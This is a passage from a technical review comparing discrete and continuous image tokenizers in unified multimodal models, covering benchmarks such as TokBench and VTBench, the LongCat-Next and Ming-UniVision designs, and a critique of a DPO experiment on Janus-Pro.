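| FLUX.1-dev | Continuous | 8 × 8 | 75.9% | 0.76 |
| No tokenizer, only resizing | – | – | 93.0% | 0.93 |

The best continuous tokenizers preserve text far better than discrete ones, but the two groups overlap. UniTok, a discrete tokenizer, preserves more text than Stable Diffusion XL's continuous one, and LlamaGen's discrete tokenizer improves sevenfold on text with a finer grid. The closest thing to a controlled test is Cosmos, a family of video tokenizers with discrete and continuous versions of the same design. At moderate compression, Wu and colleagues could read 45% of the words after reconstruction with the continuous version and 30% with the discrete one. At stronger compression, the figures were 19% and 1%.

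*VTBench* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tests fine texture on 100 images full of patterns and small details. It reports PSNR, a logarithmic score on which 10 more points means a tenth of the squared pixel error. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, FLUX.1-dev reached 41.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached 37.4. The best discrete tokenizer, from the image generator Infinity, reached 31.1, so its squared error was about four times that of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The same discrete tokenizer did much better on text. The reading program got 4.4% of the characters on film posters wrong, against 5.2% for FLUX.1-dev and almost none for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

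The training loss also affects which details a tokenizer preserves. *InsightTok* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps LlamaGen's budget of 16,384 codebook entries and one token for every 16 by 16 pixels, but changes the training. A detector finds the words and faces in each training image, and a recognition network compares these regions before and after reconstruction. Any difference adds to the loss in proportion to the size of the region. With the same number of bits per image, the share of readable words at 512 by 512 pixels rose from 15% to 53%, and face similarity rose from 0.25 to 0.36. Some of this gain may come from a larger network, since InsightTok has 426 million parameters and LlamaGen's tokenizer has about 72 million.

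The same experiment helps resolve the disagreement between Sun and colleagues and the NextStep-Team over whether discrete tokens still limit reconstruction. InsightTok and LlamaGen's tokenizer have the same reconstruction FID, 0.69, although one preserves more than three times as many words as the other. A tokenizer can therefore score very well on FID, the usual measure, and still ruin small lettering. The NextStep-Team's worry about quantisation loss was justified for the tokenizers of the time, at least for text and faces.

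### More bits per token

A larger codebook lets each token carry more information, but each doubling adds only one bit. The codebook of Emu3.5, the successor to Emu3, has 131,072 entries, eight times as many as Janus-Pro's, which gives it 17 bits per token instead of 14. In the tests by Yue and colleagues, Emu3.5's tokenizer preserved 42% of the words. Much larger codebooks become slow to search and hard to train.

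Using several codebooks can reduce the rounding error further. In product quantisation, as Li and colleagues define it, the tokenizer cuts each vector into parts and gives every part its own codebook. Eight codebooks of 4,096 entries would allow 2⁹⁶ combinations from only 32,768 stored vectors. Residual quantisation instead rounds the whole vector, then rounds the remaining error with a second codebook, and so on. In the earlier example, (0.9, 0.2) became (1, 0), which leaves an error of (−0.1, 0.2). If the second codebook contains (−0.1, 0.1), adding it to (1, 0) gives (0.9, 0.1), which is closer to the original.

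Lookup-free quantisation removes the stored list. The tokenizer keeps only the sign of each number, so (0.7, −0.2, 0.1) becomes (1, −1, 1), one of eight possible tokens. With 32 numbers, there are over four billion possible tokens, and the tokenizer doesn't have to search through them. The video generator MAGVIT-v2 introduced this method, according to *UniWeTok* (2026). *UniWeTok* applies a binary codebook of 2¹²⁸ entries to unified models.

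With enough bits, the gap in reconstruction can close. Yu and colleagues held the number of tokens at 256 per image and raised the codebook from 2¹⁰ to 2²⁵⁶ entries. The largest codebook gave a reconstruction FID of 0.33, against 0.62 for the original Stable Diffusion's continuous tokenizer, which has the same nominal budget of 65,536 bits. With a quarter of those bits, they still reached 0.50. *BitDance* (Ai, Han and colleagues, 2026) also used 2²⁵⁶ possible tokens and got a PSNR of 25.3, slightly above the 24.8 of DC-AE, a continuous tokenizer that compresses half as strongly. Neither of these continuous tokenizers is the strongest available. On *TokBench*, FLUX.1-dev preserves more than four times as many words as DC-AE. Still, the results suggest that rounding itself is not what ruins the image.

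### The cost of a huge vocabulary

A larger codebook makes generation harder, because the generator in Janus-Pro's design has to compute a probability for every entry. Ai and colleagues calculate that with 2³² entries, the final layer alone would need about 4.4 trillion parameters. Infinity avoids this by predicting each bit of a token separately, but then the bits can't depend on one another. If two bits have to match and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, separate predictions will produce a mismatch half the time.

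Yu and colleagues let the model fill in a token's bits over a few passes, so later bits can take earlier ones into account. Their model reached an FID of 0.99 on ImageNet, better than the continuous models they compared it with. Ai and colleagues use a small diffusion network to produce real numbers for each group of tokens, then keep only the signs of those numbers. Their largest model scores 0.86 on GenEval, compared with 0.63 for Transfusion's best version and 0.39 for the Chameleon model Meta released.

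The second solution puts a diffusion network inside the generator, so DPO cannot use the exact image probability that it has on Janus-Pro. It would have to rely on the same kind of approximation as for continuous latents, even though the final tokens are discrete.

Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction have also caught up with diffusion models at following prompts. *MOETOK* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a DPG-Bench score of 87.6 for a unified model trained this way. On that and other benchmarks, the model matches or beats diffusion models such as Qwen-Image. However, these benchmarks mostly test whether the image contains the right things and barely measure texture.

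Recent evidence favors continuous representations on appearance. In *From Tokens to Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Susladkar and colleagues (2026) converted two unified models from discrete token generation to continuous flow matching, with most of the weights frozen. Realism improved substantially, with FID falling from 16.2 to 9.3 in one model and from 13.3 to 8.9 in the other, while accuracy fell slightly, with GenEval dropping by 0.04 and 0.03. But the converted models also learned from a strong continuous image generator and from about six million additional image–text pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from dropping the codebook.

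### A limit that preference training can't move

The tokenizer puts a ceiling on preference training. DPO and GRPO on tokens change the probabilities of token sequences. They don't change the decoder, which turns a given sequence v into the same image D(v) before and after training. If R is the score that people or a reward model give to an image, then

average score = Σ p(v | prompt) × R(D(v)) ≤ the highest R(D(v)) of any sequence v

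where the sum runs over all token sequences. Preference training can shift probability towards the best images that the decoder is able to draw. If no sequence leads to a readable shop sign at a certain size, no number of preference pairs will produce one. A continuous model with a frozen decoder has such a ceiling too, but usually a higher one.

Wu and colleagues treat reconstruction as a measure of this upper bound. It is a reasonable guide, but a reconstruction is only one of the images the decoder can produce. Reconstruction requires a particular face, whereas any convincing face satisfies a prompt for "an old fisherman", so a tokenizer that fails to preserve a person's identity might still allow good portraits. Developers can also raise the upper bound by retraining the decoder or replacing it with a diffusion decoder, as in X-Omni.

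What the tokenizer loses matters for the dispute about holistic quality, and the losses are worst for small things. With LlamaGen's tokenizer at 512 by 512 pixels, Wu and colleagues could read 40% of the large words but under 1% of the small ones. The arrangement of objects in a picture takes up far more space than a large word, and a blurred photograph is usually still well composed. Anatomy is less clear, because a distant hand may cover only a few tokens. The tokenizer's ceiling on image quality is therefore a poor explanation of why preference training would fail to improve composition, at least.

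A faulty decoder alone also can't explain why Rao and Rachuri's DPO loss barely moved during training. The loss doesn't depend on the decoder, so even then it could have fallen a long way while the images stayed as blurred as before. The problem must have arisen before decoding.

The tokenizer could weaken the preference signal itself by removing differences between images. Suppose two photographs differ only in the sharpness of some small lettering, and people prefer the sharper one. If the encoder turns both into the same 576 tokens, any model gives them equal probability, so the preference margin stays at zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. If the sequences are nearly identical, the signal depends on the few tokens that differ. Two images from outside the model can end up with identical tokens when they differ only in fine detail. This is much less likely when they differ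 in composition, and it can't happen with two different images that the model generated itself, as long as the developers keep the original tokens.

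## LongCat-Next and Ming-UniVision: one representation for understanding and generation

A tokenizer for image generation has to preserve enough of a picture to reconstruct it. A unified model also has to answer questions about pictures, which takes different information. For example, a model needs features that are similar for all dogs, regardless of fur or lighting, to recognise a dog, but it needs those details to draw a particular one.

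Janus-Pro avoids the conflict by using two encoders. It reads images with SigLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. But a model with separate encoders can't directly read an image it has just generated. It first has to turn the image into pixels and then encode those pixels again (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Twins*).

### How far meaning and detail conflict

Each kind of encoder is poor at the other's task. *OpenVision 3* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares images rebuilt from the features of CLIP, which resembles SigLIP, with images rebuilt from the latents of FLUX.1's variational autoencoder. The PSNR was 17.4 with CLIP and 32.9 with the autoencoder, so the squared error with CLIP was about 35 times as large. For recognition, *MergeTok* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a simple classifier, given a photograph's tokens, correctly names the main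 object. The classifier was right 47.6% of the time with LlamaGen's tokenizer and 78.3% of the time with the paper's own tokenizer, which also learns to match the features of an image-recognition network.

Gong and colleagues measured how the two kinds of features differ. SigLIP 2 outputs 768 numbers at each position, but among images of one category these vary in only about 15 independent ways. FLUX.2's autoencoder outputs 128 numbers, which vary in about 35 ways. Its latents also contain far more fine-scale variation, most of which remains when the category is known. A prompt therefore determines much of an image's meaning but little of its texture, and the generator has to fill in the rest.

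Continuous features can support both reconstruction and understanding, though. OpenVision 3 adds a new encoder on top of FLUX.1's frozen autoencoder and trains it for reconstruction, captioning and matching images with text. Images reconstructed from its features reach a PSNR of 30.9. On SeedBench, a set of questions about pictures, a language model given these features scored 63.3, compared with 61.2 with CLIP. Training for either goal alone also helped with the other. LongCat-Next tests whether discrete tokens can serve both goals too.

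### LongCat-Next's tokenizer

The Chinese company Meituan released LongCat-Next in March 2026. According to *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), the model handles text, images and speech entirely as discrete tokens, and it uses the same image tokens for reading and generating. An image passes through these stages:

1. An encoder from Qwen2.5-VL, already trained to support question answering, turns each area of 28 by 28 pixels into one feature vector. It accepts images of any shape and size up to a limit.
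2. Residual quantisation turns this vector into eight indices, from coarse to fine, each with its own codebook of 16,384 entries. That makes 112 bits per position.
3. The language model has a learned vector for every index and adds up the eight vectors to get one input. When it generates an image, it takes one step per position, and a small additional network produces the eight indices.
4. A decoder with 400 million parameters computes the pixels, and a diffusion model then sharpens them. Without this last step, the pictures look too smooth.

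LongCat-Next's tokens can carry about 2.6 times as many bits per pixel as Janus-Pro's. The more important difference is that LongCat-Next starts from an encoder trained to capture meaning, while Janus-Pro uses LlamaGen's tokenizer, which was trained to reconstruct pictures.

That choice loses image detail. The LongCat Team tested how well a small decoder could rebuild images from the outputs of several frozen encoders. A standard vision transformer with random weights reached a PSNR of 30.5, but the same network after ordinary training reached only 21.9, because training had removed pixel information that the untrained network preserved. Qwen's encoder scored lower still, at 18.2. The team accepts this loss for now because they want the tokens to preserve the content of an image rather than its exact pixels.

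### Does rounding harm understanding?

The LongCat Team also compared discrete and continuous features directly, with the same amounts of training data for both. OCRBench tests the reading of text in images on a scale up to 1,000, DocVQA has questions about documents, and MMMU has university-level questions with pictures. Each cell gives the continuous score first and the discrete score second:

| Training tokens (first stage + later stages) | OCRBench | DocVQA | MMMU |
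|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion + 4 billion | 779 / 598 | 88.2 / 78.0 | 49.8 / 44.8 |
| 5 billion + 4 billion | 776 / 720 | 88.9 / 86.7 | 49.1 / 48.0 |
| 5 billion + 300 billion | 858 / 844 | 96.0 / 96.0 | 58.0 / 60.0 |

The discrete version was far behind the continuous one after little training, especially at reading text, but nearly caught up with enough training. The developers attribute this to the language model receiving continuous features ready-made but having to learn the vectors for discrete tokens from scratch. A small experiment can therefore make discrete tokens look worse than they are. The result doesn't carry over to every tokenizer. Janus-Pro's image tokens, for example, have 14 bits per position and come from an encoder that was not trained to support question answering.

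The released LongCat-Next model has 68.5 billion parameters, uses about 3 billion of them per token, and was trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. It comes close to Qwen3-VL-A3B at understanding images. That model also uses about 3 billion parameters per token but does not generate images. LongCat-Next scored 70.6 on MMMU, compared with 74.2 for Qwen3-VL-A3B, and 83.1 compared with 80.1 on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning with pictures.

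LongCat-Next scored 0.84 on GenEval, slightly below Qwen-Image's 0.87. On LongText-Bench, which tests long passages of lettering in generated images, it scored 93.2 for English, against 94.3 for Qwen-Image and 1.9 for Janus-Pro. Earlier discrete tokenizers reproduced small lettering worst in reconstruction tests, so the LongText-Bench result is strong evidence that the weakness came from those tokenizers and not from discrete representation in general.

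A shared representation could still fail if training for one task made the model worse at the other. The LongCat Team trained one model on 100 billion tokens of understanding data, another on 100 billion tokens of generation data, and a third on 50 billion tokens of each. After equal amounts of training data for each task, the mixed model's loss was 0.006 higher than the specialised model's on understanding and 0.02 lower on generation. By then the mixed model had trained on twice as much data in total, so the additional training may explain part of its lower loss on generation.

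### GRPO for both abilities

Since LongCat-Next computes a probability for every index, GRPO works without the added noise that Flow-GRPO needs. The only change is that each position now has eight indices instead of one. The training objective adds up a separate term for each level of the tokenizer:

w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w₈G₈

Here G₁ to G₈ are the usual clipped GRPO terms for the eight indices, which all share one advantage. The developers can use the weights w₁ to w₈ to set how much the coarse and fine levels count. The decoder stays frozen.

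Meituan scored the generated images with four kinds of reward:

- **General capability:** a detector finds the objects, and the reward depends on whether their number, colours, positions and other attributes match the prompt.
- **Text rendering:** a recognition model reads the lettering, and the reward depends on how many edits would turn it into the requested text.
- **Prompt agreement:** a vision-language model judges whether the image fits the prompt.
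- **Image quality:** HPS, an aesthetic score and another reward model called UnifiedReward estimate how much people would like the image.

For understanding, the model answered questions about images. The developers had a model answer each question four times and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. When every answer to a question gets the same score, all advantages are zero and GRPO has no training signal.

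The gains that Meituan reports come from a smaller test model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen language model, with about 30,000 examples for understanding and 40,000 for generation:

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| GenEval, counting | 71.3 | 78.8 |
| GenEval, position | 74.8 | 81.5 |
| GenEval, colours on the right objects | 72.2 | 76.8 |
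| MMMU | 64.2 | 66.5 |
| MathVision (mathematics with pictures) | 49.3 | 53.5 |
| RealWorldQA (questions about everyday scenes) | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| ChartQA (questions about charts) | 88.6 | 92.1 |

Only two of the reported scores got worse, both slightly. One was GenEval's single-object test, which fell from 100 to 99.7. The table can't show whether training one ability affected the other, because that would require a comparison with a model trained on only one of them.

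These results count against the broad reading of Rao and Rachuri's claim. No single patch shows whether a picture contains four cups or five, or whether a dog is to the left of a bench. GRPO still improved counting and position, even though it gave all tokens of an image the same advantage. The evidence on composition and anatomy is weaker. The image-quality reward rose steadily during training, but a model can learn to score higher on a reward model without making better pictures, and the only before-and-after tests of generation come from GenEval. GenEval is similar to the detector-based reward, which probably made gains there easier.

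Training on understanding was unstable at first. Token probabilities computed when the model generated an answer differed slightly from those computed during the update, usually by about 0.001. For a few tokens, though, the probability was above 0.4 during generation and as low as 0.01 during the update. One such token could make the rest of an answer incoherent, and training then made the incoherent text more likely. Standard corrections only delayed training's collapse. The solution was to discard every answer that contained a token with a large mismatch, along with answers whose tokens were unusually unpredictable overall.

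### Ming-UniVision's continuous alternative

Inclusion AI, part of the Chinese company Ant Group, took the opposite approach five months before LongCat-Next. *Ming-UniVision* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that quantisation error limits both the quality of generated images and the meaning that tokens can carry, which harms understanding. Its tokenizer, MingTok, therefore has no codebook. It reconciles meaning and detail by handling them one after the other:

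1. An encoder compresses an image of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 32 real numbers each.
2. A second network, the semantic decoder, expands the 32 numbers at each position to 1,024. The language model reads these larger features.
3. A pixel decoder reconstructs the image from the same 1,024 numbers, so they have to preserve visual detail as well as meaning.

During training, MingTok fills in hidden parts of the image. The compact latents learn to predict the features of DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, and the expanded features learn to predict those of a network like CLIP.

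Ming-UniVision generates a picture one position at a time, as NextStep-1 does. A small flow-matching network produces the next 32 numbers, the semantic decoder expands them, and the result goes back into the language model. This works because the semantic decoder attends only to earlier positions. The model can therefore read its own picture, or edit it over several rounds, without converting it to pixels.

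Huang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter language model to test the benefit of sharing one tokenizer between understanding and generation. With CLIP used for understanding, replacing an ordinary autoencoder with MingTok for generation raised the GenEval score from 0.36 to 0.46. Using MingTok for understanding too raised GenEval by only another 0.005 and the average understanding score by about one point. Most of the gain in generation therefore came from a better generation tokenizer rather than from sharing it. All the variants were continuous, so the experiment didn't test the claim about quantisation.

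Models trained only to generate also remained better at generation than jointly trained ones, though sharing MingTok narrowed the gap. Meituan found the reverse, but it measured the loss at equal amounts of generation data, whereas Huang and colleagues tracked generation performance during training.

### Comparing the two models

| | LongCat-Next | Ming-UniVision |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | 8 indices per 28 × 28 pixels | 32 real numbers per 32 × 32 pixels |
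| Parameters (total / used per token) | 68.5 billion / about 3 billion | 16 billion / 2.8 billion |
| MMMU | 70.6 | 40.3 |
| MathVista | 83.1 | 66.6 |
| OCRBench | 865 | 724 |
| GenEval | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| DPG-Bench | 84.7 | 82.1 |

The models use similar numbers of parameters per token, but LongCat-Next has over four times as many in total, and its training included long chains of written reasoning. MMMU and MathVista depend heavily on knowledge and reasoning, so the large gaps on those benchmarks provide almost no evidence about image representation.

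The OCRBench comparison is more relevant. Huang and colleagues attribute Ming-UniVision's weakness at reading text to strong compression and to a semantic decoder that can use only earlier positions. The model's latent for a 512 by 512 image has 8,192 numbers, an eighth as many as Qwen-Image's. Continuous values evidently don't guarantee legible text if there are too few of them. But the data and backbones differ here too, so Meituan's own comparison, which uses equal amounts of data, is much better evidence that quantisation needn't harm understanding.

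LongCat-Next and Ming-UniVision generate images about equally well. They can't be compared on preference training because Ming-UniVision's training ended with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good examples.

### Tokenizers that combine both forms

Gong and colleagues try to avoid the choice with Twins, which joins SigLIP 2's 768 numbers and the FLUX.2 autoencoder's 128 numbers at every position. Both parts are continuous, so Twins combines meaning with detail rather than discrete with continuous representations. A diffusion model trained on the joint features learned the SigLIP part well but the autoencoder part poorly. Images decoded from the autoencoder part had an FID of 14.4, against 4.0 for a model trained on that part alone. Gong and colleagues then multiplied each squared error in the autoencoder part by the size of the error, so that an error twice as large counts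 eight times as much instead of four. This brought the FID down to 3.8. They tested generation only on ImageNet categories, without written prompts.

MergeTok, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, has a continuous and a discrete branch that share an encoder, and a developer can attach a generator to either. The encoder groups similar parts of the image, and training encourages different groups to use different codebook entries. In a smaller version, the complete method lowered the discrete branch's reconstruction FID from 1.12 to 0.96. In the larger version, the continuous branch still reconstructed images better, with an FID of 0.47 against 0.78 for the discrete branch. Generation FID was nearly equal, at 1.79 for continuous latents and 1.93 for discrete tokens, although the generators differed.

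CDD-VT, introduced in *Wave-Particle (Continuous–Discrete) Dualistic Visual Tokenization for Unified Understanding and Generation* (Chen, Ju and colleagues, 2025), represents each image patch as a weighted sum of codebook vectors, using a few for a plain patch and many for a complicated one. Its tests show the conflict between meaning and detail on a small scale. Going from one vector to ten for every patch improved reconstruction FID from 0.41 to 0.27 but lowered classification accuracy from 65.8% to 63.9%. The adaptive version reached an FID of 0.37 and an accuracy of 66.5%. For preference training, however, CDD-VT belongs with the continuous models, because its weights are real numbers and the proposed generator predicts continuous values, so DPO would have no exact token probabilities to work with.

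## Janus-Pro with 288 preference pairs: no improvement in its images

LongCat-Next's gains came from GRPO, so they don't settle the narrower claim about DPO on a fixed set of pairs. That claim comes from Rao and Rachuri's March 2026 study of Janus-Pro. They set out to learn whether DPO can improve a unified model's answers and its images at the same time, or whether the two tasks interfere with each other. The images didn't improve even when they trained the model on images alone.

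### How they trained Janus-Pro

Rao and Rachuri used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro. They kept most of the network frozen and trained LoRA adapters (small matrices added alongside the existing weights) and the layer that outputs image token probabilities. Each run had 1,000 steps with one preference pair per step, a learning rate of 0.000001 and β = 0.1.

They built all their preference pairs automatically from COCO, a collection of photographs with captions:

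- **Photographs against generated images (288 pairs).** Janus-Pro generated an image for each of about 400 captions. The real photograph was the chosen image and the generated one the rejected image. Rao and Rachuri kept only the pairs in which CLIP rated the photograph as the better match for the caption.
- **Generated images against each other (153 pairs).** Janus-Pro generated two images for each of 200 captions, at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2. A higher temperature makes the model pick improbable tokens more often. CLIP decided which image was better, and pairs with nearly equal scores dropped out.
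- **Answers about photographs (1,300 pairs).** Janus-Pro answered each question twice, with differently worded instructions. The chosen answer was the one that covered more of what COCO's captions mention.

Rao and Rachuri compared seven training strategies. One trained only on answers and another only on images. The other five trained on both and differed in how they combined the two losses. One of these weighted the losses equally, three gave more weight to the loss for answers, and one, PCGrad, removed the part of each task's gradient that conflicted with the other's. Rao and Rachuri also tried training a separate adapter for each task, then either averaging the adapters' weights or switching between the adapters according to the task.

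For the evaluation, the model generated 200 images in each of three runs with different random seeds. The temperature was 0.1, so it nearly always picked the most probable token. CLIPScore was computed with a larger CLIP model than the one used to select the preference pairs. The understanding score runs from 0 to 6 and mostly reflects how many details from COCO's captions an answer mentions.

### The results

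| Training | Understanding score, 7B | CLIPScore, 7B | CLIPScore, 1B | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 26.87 | 25.10 | – |
| Answers only | 2.75 | 26.82 | 24.85 | 0.219 |
| Images only (288 pairs) | 2.50 | 26.74 | 24.13 | 0.691 |
| Both, equal weights | 2.49 | 26.93 | 24.64 | 0.693 |
| Both, PCGrad | 2.51 | 26.72 | 24.62 | 0.689 |
| Both, weights from gradient lengths | 2.50 | 27.02 | 24.39 | 0.652 |
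| Both, weights from token counts | 2.53 | 26.69 | 24.41 | 0.579 |
| Both, fixed weights of 0.93 and 0.07 | 2.52 | 26.74 | 24.45 | 0.578 |

Training on answers raised the 7B model's understanding score by 0.26 and left its images about as good as before. Training on images didn't help. CLIPScore fell slightly, from 26.87 to 26.74, and training on the 153 pairs of generated images gave almost the same score, 26.71. PickScore, the reward model trained on human comparisons, also barely changed, from 22.00 to 21.94. Combining the adapters afterwards didn't help either.

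Rao and Rachuri also measured how far each trained model had moved from the reference model. They used the KL divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities the two models assign to the same output. It was 3.84 nats (units of natural logarithm) per answer after training on answers, but only 0.041 nats per image after training on images, so the 7B model's image probabilities had hardly changed.

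The 1B model's CLIPScore, by contrast, fell by 0.97 after training on images alone. If the measurement error was about the same as for the 7B model, that drop is more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Training evidently made this model's images worse. The paper doesn't report a separate loss or divergence for this model.

### Gradients of very different lengths

The original question was whether the two tasks interfere. If the gradients for answers and images pointed in opposite directions, progress on one task would undo progress on the other. Rao and Rachuri compared 200 gradients for each task before training and found an average cosine between the tasks of −0.0001 in the 7B model and −0.003 in the 1B model. A cosine of −1 would mean opposite directions and 0 means a right angle, so there was almost no direct conflict.

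But the image gradients were about 14 times as long in the 7B model and 11 times as long in the 1B model. Rao and Rachuri attribute this mainly to the number of tokens, since the DPO loss adds up 576 terms for an image and only 30 to 100 for an answer. With equal weights, understanding then supplies only about 7% of the combined length. Their remedy is to weight each task by the length of the other task's gradient:

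weight for answers = length of image gradient / (length of image gradient + length of answer gradient)

weight for images = length of answer gradient / (length of image gradient + length of answer gradient)

If the image gradient has a length of 14 and the answer gradient has a length of 1, the weights are 0.07 for images and 0.93 for answers, and both weighted gradients have a length of 0.93. The simpler version uses token counts instead of gradient lengths and gives nearly the same weights for Janus-Pro.

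Although the imbalance is real, correcting it by reweighting recovered little, if any, of the understanding gain that joint training had lost. The understanding score rose by 0.01 to 0.04 over the untrained model, well within the noise, whereas training on answers alone had raised it by 0.26. In the 1B model, the gain was 0.15 with equal weights and 0.16 to 0.18 with the three reweighted versions, out of a possible 0.38.

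Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, give another reason to be careful with token counts. They trained small transformers to draw a 5 by 5 grid of coloured cells from a description and to answer questions about such grids. Weighting the tasks by token count lowered the average accuracy of the drawings from 99.8% to 60.7% and didn't improve the answers. The drawing task had 26 target tokens and the answering task had one, but the drawing task already had the smaller gradient, and the reweighting shrank it further. These models had only a few million parameters and learned by ordinary prediction instead of DPO. Still, the result suggests that developers should measure gradient sizes instead of inferring them from token counts.

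A cosine near zero also doesn't prove that the tasks are independent. *Beyond Layers* (2026) reports interference at image-token positions that measurements on whole sets of parameters don't reveal. *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* (2025) argues that understanding and generation share learning dynamics that make them improve together. Rao and Rachuri think the near-zero cosine is probably specific to Janus-Pro, which has separate encoders for the two tasks, and they expect more conflict in Chameleon and Emu3.

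Interference between tasks can't explain the main result, because the images didn't improve even when Rao and Rachuri trained Janus-Pro on images alone.

### The case against discrete tokens

Rao and Rachuri base their explanation on the loss, which ended at 0.691, very close to its value for a preference margin of zero, 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). They conclude that Janus-Pro gives nearly the same probability to the chosen and the rejected image, so that each pair contributes almost no signal. More pairs wouldn't help, they argue, because adding up many signals close to zero still yields very little. They blame the tokenizer after considering three other explanations:

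- **The adapter might have been unable to learn.** But an adapter of the same size, trained for the same number of steps, learned from the answers.
- **Photographs might have been a bad choice for the preferred images,** because they differ in so many ways from anything Janus-Pro generates. But the pairs of generated images led to the same result.
- **There might have been too few pairs.** But CLIPScore changed by −0.14 with 150 pairs, −0.16 with 153 and −0.13 with 288.

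The first two replies make it unlikely that the whole training setup was broken or that one odd set of pairs was responsible. The third is much weaker, because the largest dataset was less than twice the size of the smallest and also consisted of a different kind of pair.

More importantly, ruling out three other explanations doesn't establish that discrete tokens caused the failure. Rao and Rachuri didn't train a continuous model on the same pairs. If such a model had improved, that would have been evidence that discrete tokens were the cause. If it had failed in the same way, the pairs or the amount of training would have been the more likely cause.

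### What a loss of 0.691 shows

The loss does not show that the two probabilities are nearly the same, because the preference margin only measures change since the start of training.

Suppose Janus-Pro gives a photograph a log-probability of −4,200 and a generated image −3,600. The generated image is then e⁶⁰⁰ times as probable, so the model clearly distinguishes between the two. But at the start of training the reference model gives the same two log-probabilities, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693, as it would be for two identical images.

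A loss that stays at its starting value therefore shows that training has hardly changed the model, and leaves open why.

The final losses can be turned back into margins. For image training, treating the average loss as if it came from one typical pair:

- −log σ(βM) = 0.691, so βM is about 0.0043.
- With β = 0.1, the margin M is about 0.043.
- Since e⁰·⁰⁴³ is 1.044, the chosen image has become about 4% more probable relative to the rejected one.
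- The two images have 1,152 tokens between them, so the average contribution is about 0.00004 per token.

The same calculation for answers, with a loss of 0.219, gives a margin of about 14, so the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown by a factor of more than a million.

The low KL divergence and the loss near 0.693 both show that the model barely moved from its reference, so the KL divergence is not independent support for the tokenizer explanation. Rao and Rachuri themselves attribute the loss to this lack of movement. They explain the lack of movement by saying that the chosen and rejected tokens are indistinguishable, but that claim still needs evidence.

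Preference pairs that are hard to tell apart could well partly explain the lack of improvement. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) shows that, for text, how quickly DPO changes the weights depends on how distinguishable the preferences are. Slow learning on image pairs is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the codebook is the cause.

### Long gradients that mostly disagree

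The gradient measurements are also evidence against the idea that each image pair contributes almost no signal. If the network processed both token sequences in a pair the same way, their gradients would cancel in the DPO update. Instead, the resulting gradients were 14 times as long as those for answers.

Rao and Rachuri recognise this, and elsewhere they describe the image gradients as large but uninformative noise. This diagnosis is more plausible but has different consequences. If each pair pushes the weights in a different direction, averaging over many pairs can cancel the noise and leave what the pairs have in common.

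The average cosine between the gradients of successive pairs gives a rough estimate of how much the pairs have in common. It was 0.0063 for image pairs and 0.0405 for answer pairs. If all gradients are scaled to the same length, the square root of this average gives the length of the part they share, which is about 8% of the full length for images and 20% for answers. The image cosine is small and uncertain, but it was significantly higher than the cosine between the two tasks (p = 0.007), so the image gradients weren't pure noise.

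Training on one pair at a time is a poor way to find such a weak common direction. If each step had averaged the gradients of 100 different pairs, the shared part would have made up about 62% of the averaged gradient's length instead of 8%.

The optimizer, AdamW, makes this more important. It rescales its updates, so a weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step, however large the gradient is. The learning rate also declined during training, so a weight could move by roughly 0.0005 over 1,000 steps only if every step moved it in the same direction. If the directions were random, it would typically move about a thirtieth as far.

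This could explain why the same adapter learned from the answer pairs but barely learned from the image pairs. The answer pairs had a fairly consistent pattern, because the scoring favoured detailed answers and penalised very short ones. Rao and Rachuri attribute 42% of the improvement in understanding to longer answers. There were also 1,300 answer pairs, enough for the model to see a new one at every step, whereas 1,000 steps took it through the 288 image pairs about three and a half times.

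Noise may explain the lack of improvement, but nobody has repeated this experiment with larger batches. The direction that the image pairs share also may not lead to better pictures, because it might reflect the grain of COCO's photographs more than their composition.

### The same comparison with far more data

The photographs should have been the easier case for DPO, because real images differ from generated ones in consistent ways. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, tested a similar comparison on a much larger scale. Their method, DDO, borrows its central idea from DPO. It raises the probability of real images and lowers that of images from the reference model:

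loss = −log σ(β log [p(real) / p_ref(real)]) − α log σ(−β log [p(generated) / p_ref(generated)])

Here α sets the weight of the generated images. Unlike DPO, this loss doesn't need paired images. But it uses the same probability ratio, and for a model with discrete tokens the logarithm of that ratio is again a sum with one term per token. If such a sum couldn't carry information about the quality of a whole image, DDO should fail on discrete tokens too.

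Zheng and colleagues applied it to VAR, a model that generates discrete tokens from coarse to fine. They trained the 2-billion-parameter version for two rounds of at most 80 steps, with 1,024 images per step. Without guidance (a common technique for making generated images follow their label more closely), its FID fell from 4.74 to 1.79, and that of a 310-million-parameter version fell from 11.33 to 3.12. Guidance already makes the images much better, but the larger model's FID with guidance still improved from 1.92 to 1.73.

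FID compares features of complete images, so this is good evidence that a loss with one term per token can improve more than isolated patches. But the experiment differs from the Janus-Pro one. VAR generates images from category labels instead of written prompts, and matching the statistics of real photographs is different from learning what people prefer. Zheng and colleagues also searched for good values of α and kept the best checkpoints.

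One round of Zheng and colleagues' training of VAR used up to about 82,000 real images, while Rao and Rachuri had 288 preference pairs. Zheng and colleagues' peak learning rate was four times as high, and each step averaged over a thousand images instead of using a single pair. By their count, a round was less than 0.03% of VAR's original training, so even this was a small amount of training for an image model.

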